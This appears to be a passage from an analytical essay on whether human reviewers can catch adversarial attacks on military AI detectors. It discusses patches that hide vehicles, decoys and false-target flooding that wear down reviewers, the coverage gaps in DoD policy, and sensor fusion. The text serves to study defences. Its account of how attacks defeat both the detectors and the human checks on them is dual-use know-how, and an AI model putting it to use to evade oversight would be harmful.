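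How much time a reviewer has depends on the job. An analyst studying a missile base may have days, and a report from the detector gives them a reason to look at a particular spot. A reviewer in a fast campaign may have very little time. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian news report, the Washington Post wrote that Anthropic's AI helped US forces find and strike almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of fighting with Iran. One person checking them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. A team of 20 splitting the targets would have had nearly half an hour for each, but the report doesn't give the number of reviewers.

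A reviewer's judgement can prevail only if the reviewer trusts it over the machine's answer, and many of the radiologists described earlier did not. The cadets are better evidence for the premise, since they switched to the AI's wrong advice in only about 8% of their answers. The weapon's design also matters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which choose targets themselves unless an operator intervenes. With an operator-supervised weapon, a person who is unsure or too slow to intervene in effect agrees to the weapon's choice. Software can also suggest targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, and the operator remains formally in control even when accepting nearly every suggestion.

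Deceiving both the person and the model does seem harder for the enemy than deceiving the model alone. Paint that Xie and colleagues designed to look natural worked less well on detectors than paint without that restriction, and a decoy that also gives off heat and leaves tracks takes more work than a printed pattern. But some physical decoys, such as wooden rocket launchers, are not expensive. Zhang and colleagues describe transmitters that could insert false information anywhere in a radar picture and so might fool people as well as software. They see no reason for an enemy to use noise that fools only the software.

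Simple methods also worked better in their audio test. A calculated perturbation lowered a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%. Adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the perturbation was meant for software that transcribes speech.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because cheaper and more effective methods exist. But those methods, which include nets, decoys and false radar echoes, can fool people, so the human check protects least against them.

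### When the person fails along with the model

It is tempting to judge a human check by how often people make mistakes in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 10% of images wrong and a person gets 5% wrong. Multiplying the two suggests that both will be wrong on 0.5% of images, but this is correct only if their errors are unrelated. If the person's errors all fall on images that the model also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, which is ten times as many. The general formula is

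$$P(\text{both wrong})=P(\text{model wrong})\times P(\text{person wrong}\mid\text{model wrong})$$

The last term is how often the person is wrong on images that the model gets wrong. An attacker chooses images that the model will mostly get wrong, so the outcome depends almost entirely on this term.

A person's error rate on ordinary cases can be a misleading guide to how well they will catch deception. When Mirsky and colleagues altered CT scans, radiologists got 170 of 180 diagnoses wrong, compared with 1 of 60 on unaltered scans. Nearly all the altered scans also fooled the screening model. A hospital that had judged its radiologists on ordinary scans would have expected them to catch nearly every error the model made.

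In an example with invented figures, an enemy sets up 50 false targets and the model reports all of them. If they are patterns that fool only the model, a human reviewer might reject 95%, leaving an average of 2.5. If they are decoys that also look real to a person, the reviewer might reject only 30%, leaving an average of 35.

The reviewer also has to accept real targets, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 false ones. Suppose the model also reports 100 real targets, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 of them.

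| What the enemy uses | False targets accepted | Real targets accepted | Share of accepted targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false targets, no reviewer | 50 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 patterns that fool only the model | 2.5 | 95 | 97% |
| 50 decoys that also fool people | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| 40 patterns and 10 decoys | 9 | 95 | 91% |

Against decoys, the reviewer raises the share of real targets only from 67% to 73% and loses 5 real ones. In the mixed case, the 10 decoys account for 7 of the 9 false targets that get through. A test that used mostly printed patterns would therefore make the review look much better than it would be against an enemy with a few good decoys.

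The number of false targets also matters. At 30 seconds per report, the reviewer needs 75 minutes for these 150 reports. If the enemy sets up 500 false targets instead of 50, the review takes five hours, even if every false target is obvious. Zhang and colleagues describe this tactic as a way to occupy the defender's staff until the defender has to ignore the AI. They add that it also helps the defender, because every false target that a reviewer identifies becomes a training example for the next version of the model. But they didn't test false-target attacks, and they left decoys for future work.

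### When the detector reports nothing

A hiding attack defeats a reviewer who sees only the detector's reports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an area contains 100 real vehicles. The detector reports 90 of them when they are unpatched and 20 when they are patched. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will confirm those 20 but can't recover the other 80, because the reviewer never sees those images.

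The hypothetical drop from 90 to 20 is mild compared with what the best digital attacks achieve. The detector that van Lier and colleagues attacked normally found 70% of the vehicles in thermal video filmed by day. It found 37% when they added a pattern with a budget of 6, and 4% with a budget of 8. Printed patches have never reduced detection this much outdoors.

Having people review only what the detector reports is also realistic. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues used to frame their study, people can look at only a small share of the images, so software searches all of them and people confirm what it finds. A defender can add other checks, and the table compares four. The comparison assumes that the detector has found nothing in 10,000 images, 80 of which show one hidden vehicle each, and that a person needs 30 seconds per image. These figures and the success rates are invented.

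| Added check | Assumption | Vehicles found, out of 100 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The reviewer confirms every correct report | 20 | Hidden vehicles stay hidden |
| Random sample of unreported images | A person checks 200 of the 10,000 | About 22 | Finds very few vehicles |
| Second sensor | Radar finds 70% of vehicles, patched or not | 76 | More false alarms, and cost |
| Second model on the same images | It finds 40 of the patched vehicles | 40 to 60 | May fail on the same vehicles |
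| Unaided search | A person finds 60% of the hidden vehicles | 68 | Takes 83 hours |

Random samples recover hardly any vehicles, but they are a good alarm. If the reviewer checks 2% of the unreported images and recognises every vehicle in them, the chance of seeing at least one hidden vehicle is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{80}\approx 80\%$$

This takes 100 minutes. Without patches, the detector would miss only 10 vehicles, and the chance of seeing one of them would be about 18%. One missed vehicle is therefore a reason to check a larger sample, though it doesn't prove an attack. Zhang and colleagues expect that once the defender finds an attack, it will be easy to retrain the model against that pattern, with software updates taking hours. Finding the attack may take much longer, because that depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

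A drop in the number of reports can also be a warning. If a detector normally reports 90 vehicles in an area and suddenly reports 20, an analyst who knows the usual number will want to know why. Van Lier and colleagues similarly note that their own attack, which hides everything, may make operators suspicious if the detector usually reports ordinary people and cars too. But if an enemy hides only a few new vehicles and the detector still reports the many ordinary ones around them, the number doesn't drop.

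A second sensor does best in the table because paint that fools a camera should have little effect on radar. There is some evidence that attacks on one sensor work poorly on another. The pattern that van Lier's team made for daytime thermal video cut the detector's mean average precision by about 97% on such video, but by only 29% on visible-light video. A pattern made for visible light cut it by 7% on daytime thermal video and 2% on nighttime thermal video. However, an attacker with access to both video streams could make a separate pattern for each.

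The gain also depends on how the defender combines the sensors. The figure of 76 applies when a report from either the camera or the radar counts as a detection. If the software requires both to agree, and the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, it will report only 14 vehicles, fewer than the camera alone found. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to remove false targets, but it makes hiding easier because the enemy has to defeat only one sensor.

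With a second model that finds 40 vehicles, the total ranges from 40, if those include all 20 that the first model found, to 60, if the two models find entirely different vehicles. Attacks often transfer between models, so a defender should expect some overlap. Training several models can also weaken each of them. When Zhang and colleagues divided their training pictures among three classifiers, to keep two in reserve, each got only 10% to 12% right under attack, compared with 18% for a single classifier under the same attack.

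A defender could also lower the detector's threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would have kept all three patched cars in the Adelaide examples, but it would also have given the reviewer more false reports to check.

### What officials and experts have proposed

Official rules on human control do not depend on people being good at spotting deception. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It wants other autonomous weapons to be limited in their use and effectively supervised by people who can intervene in time. Its reasons are mainly legal and humanitarian, and would still apply if a machine were better than a person at recognising a decoy.

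A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to check every target. The directive lists decoys among the possible causes of failure, and it deals with deception mainly through engineering and testing. Weapons must work against adversaries who adapt, and designers must make AI components resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

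Two features of the directive limit its use against hiding attacks. It defines reducing failures as lowering unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A hidden tank causes no engagement, unlike a false target, which causes an unintended one. The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft or to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a detector that only searches surveillance images. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

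Paul Scharre, who told the story of the Marines, led the working group that drafted the directive's first version in 2012, according to his commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In earlier work he described the person as a fail-safe who can stop a weapon that has begun to fail. He also warned that if one autonomous weapon has a flaw, every weapon of the same type may fail in the same way at once. This is a better argument for human review than the claim that people see more accurately, because one pattern can fool every copy of a model, while two reviewers may make different mistakes. Even so, a convincing decoy can fool most reviewers.

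The US rules are changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive after UN talks in Geneva that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post.

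Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes Congress's work on its own rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one bill would write human judgement into law without specifying what it should involve. The bill would also require the military to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested the cadets, commented on the debate for NOTUS. The Pentagon had asked him to update the directive in 2022.

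The Geneva talks concerned a draft global agreement on autonomous weapons. Fakti, again citing the Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed a provision that a person must check certain targets identified by AI before a strike, along with a requirement that such weapons be predictable and reliable. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the negotiations and documents. The text is not yet a treaty, and countries are due to meet again in November.

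The military research agency DARPA has a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks AI-equipped battlefield systems as an enemy would. Such a team could also test human reviewers by recording how many of the attacks that fool the model fool the reviewers too.

### Better models and mixed sensors instead

Critics of the human check can argue that a defender would gain more by spending the money on the machines. Software is as reliable on the last image of a shift as on the first, and correcting it is faster than retraining people. Zhang and colleagues estimate that updating software takes hours and training personnel takes weeks.

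Their radar test is a good example of a quick correction. They simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that produce bright spots in radar pictures, on top of vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on pictures with reflectors. Simulated reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect, and real ones would draw attention to the area. The researchers expect that large enough reflectors could still hide a vehicle completely.

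Computer security may matter more than either the model or the reviewer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker with access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than a calculated perturbation. Keeping intruders out would also stop faint digital patterns without relying on a reviewer to notice them, but it would not stop physical deception with paint, nets or decoys.

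*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that well-designed systems and procedures can manage the risk even if the model remains easy to fool. A human check could be one of those procedures.

The main reply to the critics is that retraining can begin only after someone has discovered the attack. Reflectors and false targets are easy to discover, but a successful hiding attack produces no report. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend that people watch for patterns in the AI's failures, even though they favour better sensors. Robust models have not removed the need for a human check either. The best of the four that Reznik and colleagues used still got more than a third of photographs wrong under a small perturbation.

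Different types of sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine the March 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. Its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. By their account, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes.

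A person also sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but US accident investigators found that this operator had been looking at a phone. The accident is therefore evidence against relying on a bored operator as well as against combining sensors badly. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but an attacker could look for moments when the sensors and the operator were both likely to fail.

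Combining sensors with a human reviewer works better if the sensors' results determine where the reviewer looks. Zhang and colleagues propose running models on the same image at several sizes, since a patch is unlikely to work at all of them, and calling in a person when the results conflict. The same approach would work with the camera and radar in the invented example. They would disagree about 62 of the 100 vehicles, 56 detected only by the radar and 6 only by the camera. The reviewer could check those 62 places, plus any false alarms, in far less time than searching 10,000 images. Both sensors would still miss the same 24 vehicles, so the reviewer would have no reason to look for them.
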